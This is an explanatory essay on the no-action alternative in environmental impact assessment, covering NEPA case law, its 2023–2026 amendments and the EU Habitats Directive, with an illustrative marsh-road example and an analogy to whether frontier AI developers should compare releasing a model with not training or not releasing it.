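# The no-action alternative in environmental impact assessment as a model for AI decisions

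## What is the no-action alternative, and why compare it with decisions about AI?

An environmental impact assessment is a study of what a proposed project would do to its surroundings. In many countries a public authority must have one before it approves a motorway, a dam or a mine. The study usually covers several ways of carrying out the project, as well as the option of not carrying it out, which is called the no-action alternative. European texts often call it the zero option, and American road planners call it "no-build".

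The practice goes back to the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to write a detailed report, the environmental impact statement (EIS), before taking a major action with significant environmental effects. The EIS compares the proposed action with its alternatives.

Companies that build the most capable AI models study them before release, mostly to decide whether a model is safe enough once precautions are in place. That is different from asking whether people would be better off if the company did not build the model, or built it but kept it in-house. For more than fifty years, environmental law has required people who want to build things to consider a question similar to the second one.

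### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a state highway department wants to run a four-lane road across a marsh between two towns. It can build the road, build it with mitigation (changes or added measures that reduce the project's harm), or leave the marsh alone.

The process starts when an agency identifies a need for action or receives a proposal from someone who wants a permit, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *A Citizen's Guide to NEPA* (2021), a handbook from the White House body that oversees the Act. The agency then decides how much study the proposal needs. Historically, agencies have cleared 95% or more of actions with very little study because they fall into listed categories that are normally harmless, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). About 4% get a short study, which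 US agencies call an "environmental assessment", and 1% or fewer get a full impact statement. A new road through a marsh would probably need a full impact statement.

Next the department writes a statement of purpose and need, which explains what the road is for. In guidance from 1987, the Federal Highway Administration suggested needs a department might show, such as too little capacity for present traffic, a missing link in the network or a high accident rate. The statement may be only a few paragraphs long, but planners judge every alternative against it. A better bus service might meet the purpose of relieving congestion between the towns, but only a road can meet the purpose of providing a four-lane crossing of the marsh. According to the Federal Highway Administration, the statement shapes which alternatives planners consider, which they study closely and which they finally choose.

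After settling the purpose, the department draws up its alternatives. The 1987 guidance listed four kinds for highway planners to consider: no action, better management of the existing roads (ridesharing, bus and carpool lanes, signal timing), mass transit, and one or more roads. No action normally included minor safety and maintenance work on the existing road. The guidance also called for departments to develop every reasonable alternative, including no action, in comparable detail so that readers could weigh them against each other.

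Then comes prediction. For each alternative, staff estimate the likely benefits and harms: noise, air quality, lost farmland, displaced households, effects on local business. They also work out what mitigation could achieve. On the marsh road that might mean carrying the carriageway on piers so that water still flows beneath it. The marsh covers 40 hectares today and the drive takes 20 minutes. Some invented figures for twenty years from now give an idea of the result:

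| Option | Marsh remaining | Peak journey | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 24 hectares | 15 minutes | $60 million |
| Build with mitigation | 33 hectares | 15 minutes | $95 million |
| Do not build | 36 hectares | 30 minutes | $5 million |

The marsh shrinks and the traffic thickens even if nobody builds anything, which is why the bottom row differs from the present.

Under the rules that the 2021 handbook describes, the agency published a draft statement and took public comments for at least 45 days. It then issued a final statement and normally waited another 30 days before signing a record of decision. That record had to name the alternatives the agency had considered and identify the one that was best for the environment, though the agency did not have to choose it. The record also had to set out any commitments on mitigation and monitoring.

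The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the repeal of those government-wide rules on 8 January 2026. Each agency now works under its own procedures, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's running timeline. The Act itself still requires the detailed statement and the comparison of alternatives, so the sequence from proposal to decision remains a fair guide to how an assessment works, though the details now vary more between agencies.

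### Baseline and option

The bottom row of the table has two uses, and much of the argument about no-action alternatives comes from confusing them.

One use of the no-action alternative is as a baseline. Assessors predict the state of the world with and without the project, and the difference is the project's effect. The plain road would shrink the marsh by 12 hectares, from 36 to 24, and the road on piers would shrink it by 3. If the assessors compared the road with today's marsh instead, they would attribute losses of 16 and 7 hectares to it, four of which would have happened anyway. The same change of baseline would reduce the road's measured benefit from 15 minutes saved to 5. The choice of baseline can therefore make the same project look better or worse. In one California case, a city made a development's impacts look smaller by measuring them mostly against a huge unbuilt office park,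 when the site was vacant land.

The other use of the no-action alternative is as an option the agency could choose. Not building keeps 36 hectares of marsh and saves at least $55 million, but it leaves people with a half-hour drive. Some people would prefer that. For the no-action alternative to work as an option, the document has to present it as a course of action with its own advantages, and the officials who read the document have to be free to choose it.

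The Council on Environmental Quality's most quoted guidance on the subject, *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981, since withdrawn), describes the no-action analysis both as a benchmark for comparing the size of the other alternatives' effects and as an example of a reasonable alternative in its own right. The council wanted the analysis even where a court or Congress had ordered the agency to act because, it said, Congress, the public and the President needed the information.

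A document can easily use the no-action alternative as a baseline without considering it as a real option. The Maryland Transportation Authority's *Alternative 1*, a short display panel from a road study, gives one reason for including the no-build option: it "serves as a benchmark". The full study may well have gone further. But New York City (2025) takes a similar approach in its manual for environmental reviews. No action is the only alternative that the manual requires city agencies to consider, and it describes the no-action analysis as "essentially equivalent" to the forecast of the future without the project that they already prepare as a baseline. An agency could follow that advice fully without ever asking whether it should drop the project.

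The statement of purpose can rule out the no-action alternative. If the purpose is to build something, then building nothing fails by definition. The Federal Highway Administration warns in its training material that a no-build alternative may not address a project's purpose and need. In one such case, reported in the Environmental Law Reporter (1997), a federal highway official approved a road in 1996 after concluding that, of the alternatives in the impact statement, "only" the two road options adequately met the project's purpose and need. Opponents sued, and the district court refused to halt the work. This reasoning is not improper in itself, because if a town needs a road, an option that leaves the need unmet has a real defect. It becomes a problem when the drafters define the purpose so narrowly that no evidence about the marsh could change the decision.

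The Council on Environmental Quality's 1981 answers defined "no action" differently for two situations. When an agency revises a plan for land it already manages, no action means continuing under the present plan, because leaving a forest with no management at all is unrealistic. When the proposal is a new project, no action means that the project does not happen. In both situations, the agency had to include what other people would predictably do in response. In the council's example, if refusing permission for a railway to a facility would lead someone to build a road and send lorries down it, the no-action analysis had to include the lorries. When someone else's similar project replaces a forgone one, this is called substitution.

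### Procedural and substantive duties

Laws can attach two kinds of duty to an assessment. A procedural duty requires a decision-maker to examine and record something before deciding, but does not restrict what they decide. A substantive duty limits what they may decide.

NEPA is a procedural law. The Supreme Court, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The council's chairman, Scarlett (2025), told agencies in *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* that it is "a purely procedural statute". The highway department may therefore build the plain road even after publishing a statement showing that it is the worst of the three options for the marsh.

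Courts can still enforce this duty, typically by canceling an agency's decision if the agency skipped the required review. But NEPA does not let a court tell the agency to choose the marsh over the road, so the agency can complete the study and approve the same road again. A procedural duty has to work indirectly, by informing officials and the public, and through the delay and embarrassment that a bad record can cause.

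The marsh road would probably be subject to a substantive duty as well. Putting fill material into protected wetlands in the United States requires a permit under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, and the permit guidelines generally rule out a project if a practicable alternative would do less damage to the aquatic environment. AASHTO (2021), the association of American state highway officials, therefore advises road planners to choose an alternative that complies with both these guidelines and NEPA. On the invented figures, the guidelines would probably rule out the plain road in favor of the road on piers, unless the extra $35 million made the piers impracticable. It is much less clear that they would rule out the road on piers in favor of not building, because practicability depends partly on the project's overall purpose. The wording of that purpose therefore also affects what the department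 may lawfully do. Article 6(4) of the EU Habitats Directive is stricter still, requiring both an absence of alternatives and an overriding public interest before certain damaging projects may proceed.

### How developers make, assess and release a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. To make one, a developer gathers large amounts of text, code and images and secures many thousands of specialised chips. In pretraining, the first stage, a program adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. In post-training, the developer uses worked examples, human or automated ratings and tasks with checkable answers to train the model to follow instructions, write software and carry out long jobs with tools. Staff may use the model internally for some time before the developer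 releases it, which means making it available to people outside the company, in full or with restrictions. The developer can host the model on its own servers and sell access, perhaps only to selected customers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. It can later switch off a model it hosts, but not copies of the weights that others have downloaded.

Developers usually assess such a model in three steps. First, they test it for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. Second, they add safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse, and protecting the weights from theft. Third, they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, often under a safety policy they wrote themselves.

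In the marsh road example, this is like studying "build with mitigation" closely. Even a very good study of that option can leave out the no-action alternative. Judging a risk acceptable means comparing one option with a threshold, which doesn't show whether another option is better. Losing 3 hectares of marsh might be acceptable by any reasonable standard, but not building might still be wiser if the towns could live with the longer drive. Comparing the alternatives can also favour the project. A model that carries an uncomfortable amount of risk might still be worth releasing if it helps defenders repair software that attackers are already exploiting. An assessment limited to the model's own dangers would miss that benefit.

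A frontier model has at least two no-action alternatives, which arise at different times. If the developer doesn't train the model, it has only the models it already had. If it trains the model but doesn't release it, it has a finished model that its staff can use and a thief could steal. When the first assessment comes after training, not training is no longer an option. Highway and permit officials know this problem well. In 1981 the Council on Environmental Quality urged agencies to begin their studies early, so that an applicant would not already have "eliminated all alternatives to the proposed action" by the time the formal process started.

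The analogy is imperfect. A public agency decides about a road and answers to courts and voters, whereas a company decides about its own model, usually without needing a permit. Engineers can forecast traffic and water levels fairly well, but nobody can yet forecast the effects of a new general-purpose model with similar confidence. Substitution is also a bigger concern for AI, because several developers are racing to build much the same thing, whereas no other highway department will pave a marsh that the first one leaves alone. These differences might make a no-action analysis less informative for AI than for a road. They might also be reasons to put the analysis in writing, since developers already make assumptions about what their rivals will do, whether or not they publish those assumptions.

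Should the assessment of a frontier model also compare going ahead with the alternatives of not training the model and not releasing it? If so, the duty to compare could be procedural or substantive. A procedural duty would require the developer to make the comparison but leave it free to go ahead, while under a substantive duty some results would stop the project.

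## What does US law require agencies to say about not acting?

NEPA, as Congress passed it in 1969, did not contain the words "no action". It required an agency's detailed statement to cover five matters, including "alternatives to the proposed action". Congress replaced that phrase with a longer clause in 2023, and the original now appears only in an editorial note to the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. Between 1969 and 2023, courts and officials worked out what an agency had to say about not acting. Since February 2025, the federal government has undone much of that work.

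### From "alternatives" to "no action"

Judges almost immediately interpreted the National Environmental Policy Act to include inaction among the alternatives to a project. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a dispute about licensing nuclear power plants, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that officials must consider every possible approach to a project, "including total abandonment". In 1973 the Council on Environmental Quality issued guidelines that gave taking no action and postponing action pending further study as examples of alternatives.

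In 1978 the council issued binding regulations that called the comparison of alternatives "the heart of the environmental impact statement". Agencies had to explore all reasonable alternatives, even ones outside their own jurisdiction, and briefly explain why they dropped any. They also had to "include the alternative of no action", but the regulations no longer listed postponement.

This gave no action a special status among the alternatives. A highway department could exclude a tunnel under the marsh from its analysis by explaining that it cost too much, but it had to include the no-build option, however poorly that option served the road's purpose. The council revised its regulations more than once but kept this requirement until it rescinded them all in 2025.

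Agencies had a weaker duty to consider other alternatives. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the idea of an alternative "must be bounded by some notion of feasibility". Opponents of a nuclear plant had vaguely suggested conserving energy instead of building it, and the Court did not expect the agency to develop the idea for them.

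### What counts as not acting

In its 1981 Forty Questions guidance, the council said "no action" means continuing without change if a program is already under way, and not carrying out the project if it is a new proposal. For forest plans, the council called an alternative with no management at all "a useless academic exercise", but it expected agencies to include plans for both more and less intensive management.

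The meaning chosen for "no action" can greatly change the result. Suppose a forest plan lets companies log 1,000 hectares a year and a new plan would allow 1,200. The new plan adds 200 hectares of logging a year compared with keeping the old plan, but 1,200 compared with no logging. The council's approach makes sense if the forest service will otherwise go on logging under the old plan. It also means that the agency doesn't have to justify the first 1,000 hectares again unless it chooses to study a plan with less logging or none.

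With dams, this can last for decades, because federal hydropower licenses run that long and a renewal is one of the few occasions when the government looks at the whole dam. In *American Rivers v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1999), a federal appeals court allowed the commission to use the existing dams as its baseline when it renewed a license on Oregon's McKenzie River. The challengers had wanted a comparison with the river as it would be without the dams.

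Courts limit what an agency can treat as the status quo. In *Friends of Yosemite Valley v. Kempthorne* (2008), the National Park Service had based its no-action alternative partly on an earlier management plan that the court had already found unlawful. The court rejected the comparison because the Park Service had assumed what it was supposed to decide.

Frontier AI would raise the same problem of definition. For a developer that releases a model every few months, "no action" could mean not releasing the next one or continuing to release models at the usual rate. An assessment that used the second meaning would never compare the release schedule with stopping releases.

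### How a statement of purpose shrinks the choice

The leading case on narrow purposes is *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey*, which the appeals court in Washington decided in 1991. Burlington Air Express, a freight company, wanted to move its hub from Fort Wayne, Indiana, to Toledo, Ohio. The port authority that ran Toledo's airport planned to expand it to make room for the hub and needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). People living near the airport objected.

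The FAA examined only two options in depth: approving the expansion and doing nothing. The neighbors argued that it should have seriously considered other airports. But the agency had defined its goal as helping to launch a new cargo hub in Toledo, and a hub in Fort Wayne would not serve that goal. The majority accepted this reasoning. Clarence Thomas, then a judge on that court, wrote that an agency should consider what the applicant wants and what Congress has told the agency to promote, and Congress had told the FAA to encourage cargo hubs.

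Thomas warned that an impact statement becomes "a foreordained formality" if the agency defines its objectives so narrowly that only one option could meet them. The majority did not think the FAA had gone that far. Judge James Buckley disagreed, because he thought the agency had accepted the company's preference for Toledo without testing it.

In Toledo, the narrow purpose eliminated the other airports, which might have delivered much of the economic benefit with less noise for those neighbors. The no-action alternative remained because the regulations required it. Readers of the impact statement therefore had a choice between the full project and an option that, by the agency's own definition, achieved nothing. On the marsh road, a purpose of "providing a four-lane crossing" would likewise leave the no-build option serving only to make the project look better.

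Agencies have wide latitude in defining a project's purpose, but courts have sometimes rejected their definitions as too narrow. In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the Corps had assumed that a single reservoir must supply both the city of Marion, Illinois, and a neighboring water district. The Seventh Circuit held that the Corps should have considered whether two separate sources would work. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Bureau of Land Management* (2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected the purpose statement for a landfill near Joshua Tree National Park because the bureau had based most of it on the private developer's aims.

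An AI developer writing its own assessment would have even more freedom to define the purpose. Holding a model back would automatically fail a purpose like "to release the most capable model on the market", but an older model or a restricted release might meet one like "to help hospitals find errors in prescriptions".

### Why the agency may still choose the harmful option

An agency is still free to decide even when it defines its purpose broadly and studies a full set of alternatives. The Supreme Court's clearest ruling on this is *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). A company wanted to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service studied five levels of development, from no action to a resort with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers at a time, and then decided to permit a somewhat smaller resort.

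The valley below was the winter home of a large herd of mule deer, and state wildlife officials feared that development around the resort could cut the herd by as much as half. An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for reducing that harm before issuing the permit. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that NEPA required the agency to discuss mitigation in reasonable detail but did not require a complete plan or oblige anyone to carry one out. The Court added that the Forest Service could lawfully have decided that the benefits of downhill skiing justified losing the entire herd, as long as it followed the required procedure.

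In this case, the Court said that the Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. Because the law is purely procedural, the Forest Service had to include the no-action alternative, "no resort", in the document alongside the resorts, but it did not have to show that building the resort was better.

### The 2023 amendment

In June 2023 Congress rewrote the alternatives clause in a law that suspended the federal debt ceiling. An impact statement must now cover "a reasonable range of alternatives to the proposed agency action". The alternatives must be technically and economically feasible and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal". A passage between these two requirements calls for an analysis of "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing" the agency's action "in the case of a no action alternative".

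That passage covers the environmental harm of not acting but not the environmental benefit. In the marsh road example, the harm might be exhaust from cars queuing on the old road, and the benefit is that 36 hectares of marsh survive instead of 24. The department must still report the loss of those 12 hectares, because another clause requires it to cover the reasonably foreseeable effects of the proposed action. But the report would list that loss as a harm of building the road, and the section on not building could discuss only the exhaust.

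The instruction makes sense for some projects. If an agency refuses a solar farm, a gas plant may run for longer. If it refuses to thin an overgrown forest, a fire may destroy the whole stand. Older impact statements could ignore such losses by treating inaction as harmless. A balanced clause would have required agencies to analyze both the harms and the benefits of not acting.

The requirement at the end of the clause that alternatives meet the proposal's purpose and need creates a bigger problem. No action almost never meets it, since an agency makes a proposal because it thinks something needs doing. If the requirement covers every alternative, the clause calls for an analysis of no action and then excludes no action from the range. One reading avoids this by treating no action as a separate item exempt from the requirement, much as the 1978 regulations did. Another relies on the words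 "in the case of", so that an agency analyzes no action only if it has chosen to include it as an alternative. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect, which favors the first reading. But the wording does not settle the point, and an agency that wanted to leave no action out would have some basis in the text for doing so.

The amendment casts doubt on the use of no action as an option that an official might choose. Its use as a baseline is less doubtful, because agencies must report a project's effects, and that requires them to forecast what would happen without the project, whatever the alternatives clause means.

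The Bipartisan Policy Center (2023), a Washington think tank, described the new language as "narrowing the review of alternatives". An earlier House version would have narrowed it further by excluding options outside the agency's jurisdiction and options that did not meet a private applicant's goals. Congress left both limits out of the final text.

Dan Farber, a professor of environmental law at Berkeley, found further trouble while he was updating his casebook. In Legal Planet's *More Unforced Errors in the 2023 NEPA Amendments*, he points out that the Act now contains three overlapping duties to consider alternatives:

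| Subparagraph of section 102(2) | When it applies | Which alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| C(iii), rewritten in 2023 | Full impact statements | A reasonable range, feasible and meeting the purpose and need |
| F, new in 2023 | Not stated | "technically and economically feasible" |
| H, from the original Act | Proposals with unresolved conflicts over the use of resources | "appropriate" |

Farber asks why subparagraph C limits agencies to options that fit the proposal's goals when subparagraph F apparently does not. He also asks whether "appropriate" is broader or narrower than "feasible", and what the alternatives in F are supposed to be alternatives to. He found signs that the drafters meant F to replace H and left H in by mistake. His criticism is about the overlap between the provisions, not the passage on no action. It is still relevant to that passage, because neither F nor H requires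 alternatives to serve the proposal's purpose, a requirement that no action could fail.

Subparagraph H may be especially useful to someone who wants an agency to consider not acting. In *Bob Marshall Alliance v. Hodel* (1988), environmental groups challenged oil and gas leases on national forest land in Montana. The appeals court held that the duty now found in subparagraph H applied even though the government had not prepared a full impact statement, and that the agencies had breached it by not properly considering the option of issuing no leases. The court based its ruling on the Act itself, so the ruling does not depend on the council's regulations.

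A smaller edit in 2023 also affects the case for not acting. The original Act required agencies to report irreversible commitments "of resources", which the edit changed to "of Federal resources". Irreversibility is one of the best reasons not to start a project, because an agency that waits can still build later, but it cannot easily restore a marsh once it has built there. If a county owns the marsh, the agency may no longer have to report its loss in that part of the statement.

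### What changed in 2025 and early 2026

In January 2025, President Trump directed the Council on Environmental Quality to propose rescinding its regulations. The next month, the council issued guidance that agencies should consider the no-action alternative only if it is "feasible". Declining a project seems feasible in nearly every case unless a court order or a statute compels the agency to act, and in 1981 the council had wanted the analysis even then. But an agency that takes "feasible" to mean "meets the purpose" could omit the no-action alternative far more often.

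The regulations contained the only unconditional requirement that every impact statement include no action. They ceased to apply in April 2025, and the council made the repeal final in January 2026. It has also withdrawn the Forty Questions, which gave the government's standard explanation of what "no action" meant. Several departments, including Agriculture, Energy, Interior and Transportation, published their own new procedures on 30 June 2025. An agency's duty to address no action now depends on the 2023 clause, the agency's own procedures and whatever older court decisions still apply.

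The Supreme Court had meanwhile narrowed judges' review of impact statements in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), a case about an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had ruled that the impact statement contained too little about the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to study those effects because they came from separate projects. It also told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and depth of their reviews, and its reasoning covered the choice of feasible alternatives as well as the study of effects.

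The justices also wrote that a flaw in an impact statement need not lead a court to cancel the project's approval, at least where there is no reason to believe that the agency might reject the project after a better study. In practice, a challenger now has to show that the agency might have chosen no action. That is difficult when the agency has already approved the project, and harder still when it has ruled out no action in its statement of purpose.

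Some judges were already moving that way. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, the environmental lawyer Bookbinder (2026) writes that courts have grown far more reluctant to suspend permits over poor reviews, because they expect the agency to correct the document and reach the same result. The concession is more telling because Bookbinder is a critic of these changes. That October, Farber (2026) concluded in *What's Left of NEPA?* that the previous three years had "dramatically weakened" the Act. By then, Congress was considering a bill that would weaken it further.

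### The Act of December 2026

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of federal project approvals in decades. Lawyers analyzed the bill when four senators introduced it on 30 September, when its managers amended it in early November, and when the Senate passed it on 19 November. These analyses all predate the signing, so they are strong evidence of what the Act contains but cannot rule out late changes.

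Section 1101 of the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, would write the rule from *Methow Valley* into NEPA. It provides that nothing in NEPA "mandates a particular outcome" and describes the product of the process as "an informational document". Agencies are already free to choose the harmful option, so the section would mostly block future attempts to read NEPA as a substantive law.

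The bill seems to leave the alternatives clause largely unchanged. The most neutral guide, the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), summarizes the bill as introduced. It lists new data and technology standards and changes of terminology in the section that amends what an environmental impact statement must contain, but no new test for alternatives. One of the changes replaces "proposal" with "proposed agency action". In the 2023 clause, this would require alternatives to meet the purpose and need of the agency's action. That might help challengers a little, because when a company applies for a permit, the agency's action is its decision on the application, and an agency can decide on an application without wanting the project.

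Opponents thought that the bill as a whole would have the opposite effect. In *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter to senators, Camacho, Glicksman, Andreen and other scholars of environmental law (2026) listed the twelve provisions they considered most harmful. They headed one "Letting Developers Define the Question and Freezing the Science", and the first half of that heading suggests that applicants would control the statement of purpose and need. If so, the deference that the FAA showed in Toledo would become normal, and the bill would in effect restore the limit on applicants' goals that Congress left out in 2023. However, a heading in a letter of opposition is weak evidence of so large a change, and the Congressional Research Service's entry on the alternatives clause does not show one.

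*The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Bookbinder, 2026) quotes a provision under which agencies need not consider research that appears after they announce a review. If biologists discover during a review, which can take years, that a marsh is recovering without help, the agency could lawfully leave that finding out of its forecast for the no-build option. A rule like this would be especially damaging in AI, where a year-old study of what models can do is often badly out of date.

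The Act probably also means fewer full impact statements, and so fewer analyses of the no-action alternative. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original bill would add exclusions to the definition of a major federal action and let agencies combine several categories of normally harmless activity to avoid a longer study. It would also let functionally equivalent state, tribal or other federal reviews replace NEPA review. Bookbinder objects that the bill set no standard for judging whether those substitutes are adequate. NEPA already applied only to federal actions, so it does not cover a company that trains an AI model with its own money and needs no federal permit.

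The largest change is to what a court can do when it finds a serious flaw in an agency's study. Until now, it could cancel the approval and stop work until the agency had repaired the study. Under section 1110, by Bookbinder's account, it can only send the study back. The project's authorization "shall remain in effect" while the agency corrects its errors, and no court may issue a preliminary injunction for a breach of NEPA. Challengers have 150 days to sue instead of six years, must go straight to an appeals court, and can raise only issues they raised in their own comments. The section also writes the "substantial deference" of *Seven County* into the statute. Camacho and colleagues listed the section under the heading "No Remedy for a Proven Violation", and Bookbinder reports that the managers' amendment left the limit on remedies in place.

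Supporters of the bill expect milder effects. C2ES Action, a climate advocacy group that backed it, hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to answer objections from seventeen state attorneys general. The firm's lawyers concluded, in a memo published with C2ES Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), that the text passed by the Senate generally does not much alter the relief available under other environmental statutes. They expected NEPA to remain a "meaningful component" of the analysis agencies use to defend their permits. This fits Bookbinder's account of section 1110. An agency would still write a careful study if it needed one to defend a permit under another statute, such as the Clean Water Act. It would have much less reason to write one just to satisfy NEPA, and other statutes only sometimes require a comparison with not building.

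Even that support may be weaker for the marsh road. Bookbinder reports that for permits to fill wetlands, the bill lets courts order a correction only if the defect presents an "imminent and substantial danger to human health or the environment". The loss of 12 hectares of marsh might not meet that standard.

The Act also makes approvals harder to undo. Section 1401 bars federal agencies from revoking or materially changing many permits once they are in effect. The Arnold & Porter lawyers stress its exceptions, which include court orders and actions taken under applicable laws or regulations, while Bookbinder expects it to make permits almost permanent. Either way, the period before approval becomes more important, because it may be the government's last realistic chance to choose not to go ahead. The limits on court remedies also weaken the consequences for agencies that use that period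 poorly.

Agencies will have to write much of this into their own procedures. The original bill gave them 180 days from enactment, which would run to 1 June 2027. Those procedures will show whether a department still has to describe not building as a choice. Suppose the highway department decides it doesn't have to. It publishes a statement that covers the no-build option in one paragraph about traffic fumes, and it approves the plain road. Opponents sue within 150 days and win. Under section 1110 as Bookbinder describes it, the court returns the statement for correction and construction continues. The road may already be open by the time the department publishes a proper analysis of leaving the marsh alone.

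## When does the law forbid a project unless the public interest overrides the harm?

In the European Union, a highway department might have to give up its road if its own study showed lasting harm to the marsh. If the marsh belonged to Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected nature sites, Article 6 of the Habitats Directive (*Council Directive 92/43/EEC*, 1992) would apply. Under the directive, an authority that cannot rule out harm must refuse the project unless three conditions are met.

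### When an authority must refuse

Article 6(3) covers any plan or project that is likely to significantly affect a protected site, alone or in combination with others. The authority needs an "appropriate assessment" of the effects on the site's conservation objectives, such as maintaining the area of saltmarsh or the number of wading birds. It may approve the plan or project only if it is certain that this will not harm the site's "integrity".

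The developer usually submits the study, but the authority has to be satisfied with it. In *Waddenzee* (2004), a case about mechanical cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, the Court of Justice held that an authority may approve a project only if there is no reasonable scientific doubt that the site will be unharmed. Under NEPA, an agency can approve a project despite such doubt, provided it reports the doubt.

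A small loss can be enough to fail the test. A planned bypass around Galway, in Ireland, would have permanently destroyed about 1.5 of the 270 hectares of limestone pavement in a protected site. In *Sweetman* (2013), the Court held that such a lasting and irreparable loss harms a site's integrity if the habitat was the reason for protecting the site. By that standard, the road on piers, which would destroy 3 hectares of marsh, would probably fail too.

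Mitigation counts at this stage only if it prevents or reduces the harm itself. In *Briels* (2014), the Dutch government wanted to widen a motorway and make up for the damage to protected meadows by creating new ones elsewhere on the same site. The Court classed the new meadows as compensation, which an authority cannot consider when it judges whether a project would harm the site. The highway department could therefore count the piers as mitigation, but not new marsh planted elsewhere.

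### The three conditions for an exception

A project that fails this test can still go ahead under Article 6(4) only "in the absence of alternative solutions", for "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", and with compensation for the damage. Authorities must consider the conditions in that order, according to the European Commission's guidance on Article 6, *Assessment of plans and projects in relation to Natura 2000 sites* (2021).

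Whoever relies on the exception has to show that there are no alternatives. Portugal lost a case on this point in 2006, after approving a motorway through Castro Verde, a plain that shelters great bustards and other steppe birds, despite a negative assessment. Officials had compared several routes, but apparently none that ran outside the protected site to the west of the local villages. The Court ruled against Portugal because it had not examined such a route and nobody could immediately rule one out. It did not require proof that the route would have worked. Drivers had been using the motorway for several years by the time of the ruling, so a substantive duty can also fail to prevent harm if nobody enforces it before construction.

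The Commission expects authorities to study every feasible alternative that meets the project's aims, all in the same detail. They compare the effects on the site first, then consider social factors and cost. Cost can't be the only reason for rejecting an alternative.

If no alternative remains, the authority must identify an essential public interest that outweighs the damage. A private company can propose the project, but its own profit does not count as a public interest. In *Solvay* (2012), the Court held that works to house or expand a business qualify only in exceptional circumstances. The authority must weigh the interest against the damage case by case, and the Commission's guidance calls for stronger reasons where the site is more important or more vulnerable.

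Fewer reasons are permitted if the site hosts a priority habitat or species, meaning one that the EU considers especially at risk. The authority may then rely on human health, public safety or environmental benefits "of primary importance", but it must obtain an opinion from the Commission before relying on any other reason, such as jobs or trade. In a 2019 case about extending the life of two Belgian nuclear reactors, the Court held that protecting the electricity supply counts as "public safety" only if the country faces a genuine and serious threat of losing it.

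The last condition is compensation. The member state must take all the measures necessary to keep the network of sites coherent, and must tell the Commission what it has done. Defra's *Habitats Directive* (2012), draft guidance from the UK environment department when the country was still in the EU, called for legal, technical and financial arrangements to be in place before any damage occurred. It said the new habitat should normally be ready by then too. If the habitat might fail or would take years to mature, the developer might have to create more than the project destroyed. The authority considers compensation only after the project has met the earlier conditions, so a developer cannot use generous compensation to get past them.

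### Does "do nothing" count as an alternative?

The directive does not mention the zero option, but the Commission's guidance calls considering a "do nothing" scenario "crucial", and Defra told authorities in England that they must consider one. In the Commission's account, the scenario is a baseline for comparing the alternatives, which are different ways of achieving the project's objectives. Defra explicitly let an authority reject a less damaging option that did not deliver the project's overall objective. Not building seldom delivers that objective, so at this step "do nothing" is not normally a reason to refuse a project.

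The Commission's examples support this. A planned railway connection between Stuttgart and its suburb of Bad Cannstatt threatened the habitat of the rare hermit beetle. German authorities considered the zero option and dismissed it because it would not link the two stations. No evidence about beetles could have changed that conclusion. Spanish authorities planning a new port at Granadilla, on Tenerife, gave a more informative reason for rejecting the zero option, which was that they expected more shipping than the existing port could handle. Critics could at least test that forecast, and if it was too high, the case for not building the port became stronger.

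Comparison with the zero option can also strengthen the case for a project. In another German case, described by Defra, engineers had judged a motorway bridge unsafe and beyond repair. Under the zero option, the bridge would have closed and its traffic would have moved to other roads, where it would have done more harm to the protected site than a new bridge.

Not building has a better chance at the next step, where the authority asks whether the public interest outweighs the damage. By then the authority has ruled out every other way of meeting the project's aim, so it is in effect comparing the project with leaving the site alone. A project that passed the alternatives test because nothing else would achieve its aim can still fail here because the aim isn't important enough. Not building is also what happens if the project fails any of the three conditions, whereas under NEPA it was only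 ever one of the options in the document.

The Commission and Defra disagreed more about how broadly to define a project's aim. The Commission would define a hydropower plant's aim as producing a certain amount of renewable energy, so wind, solar and geothermal plants are possible alternatives. It also lists a better rail connection as a possible alternative to a new road. Under Defra's draft, an authority considering an offshore wind farm needed to look only at other offshore wind farms, and one considering a motorway could ignore other modes of transport. UK government guidance published in 2021 is similar. A better bus service would therefore be a serious alternative to the marsh road under the Commission's approach, but irrelevant under Defra's. The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively, so neither document settles the question.

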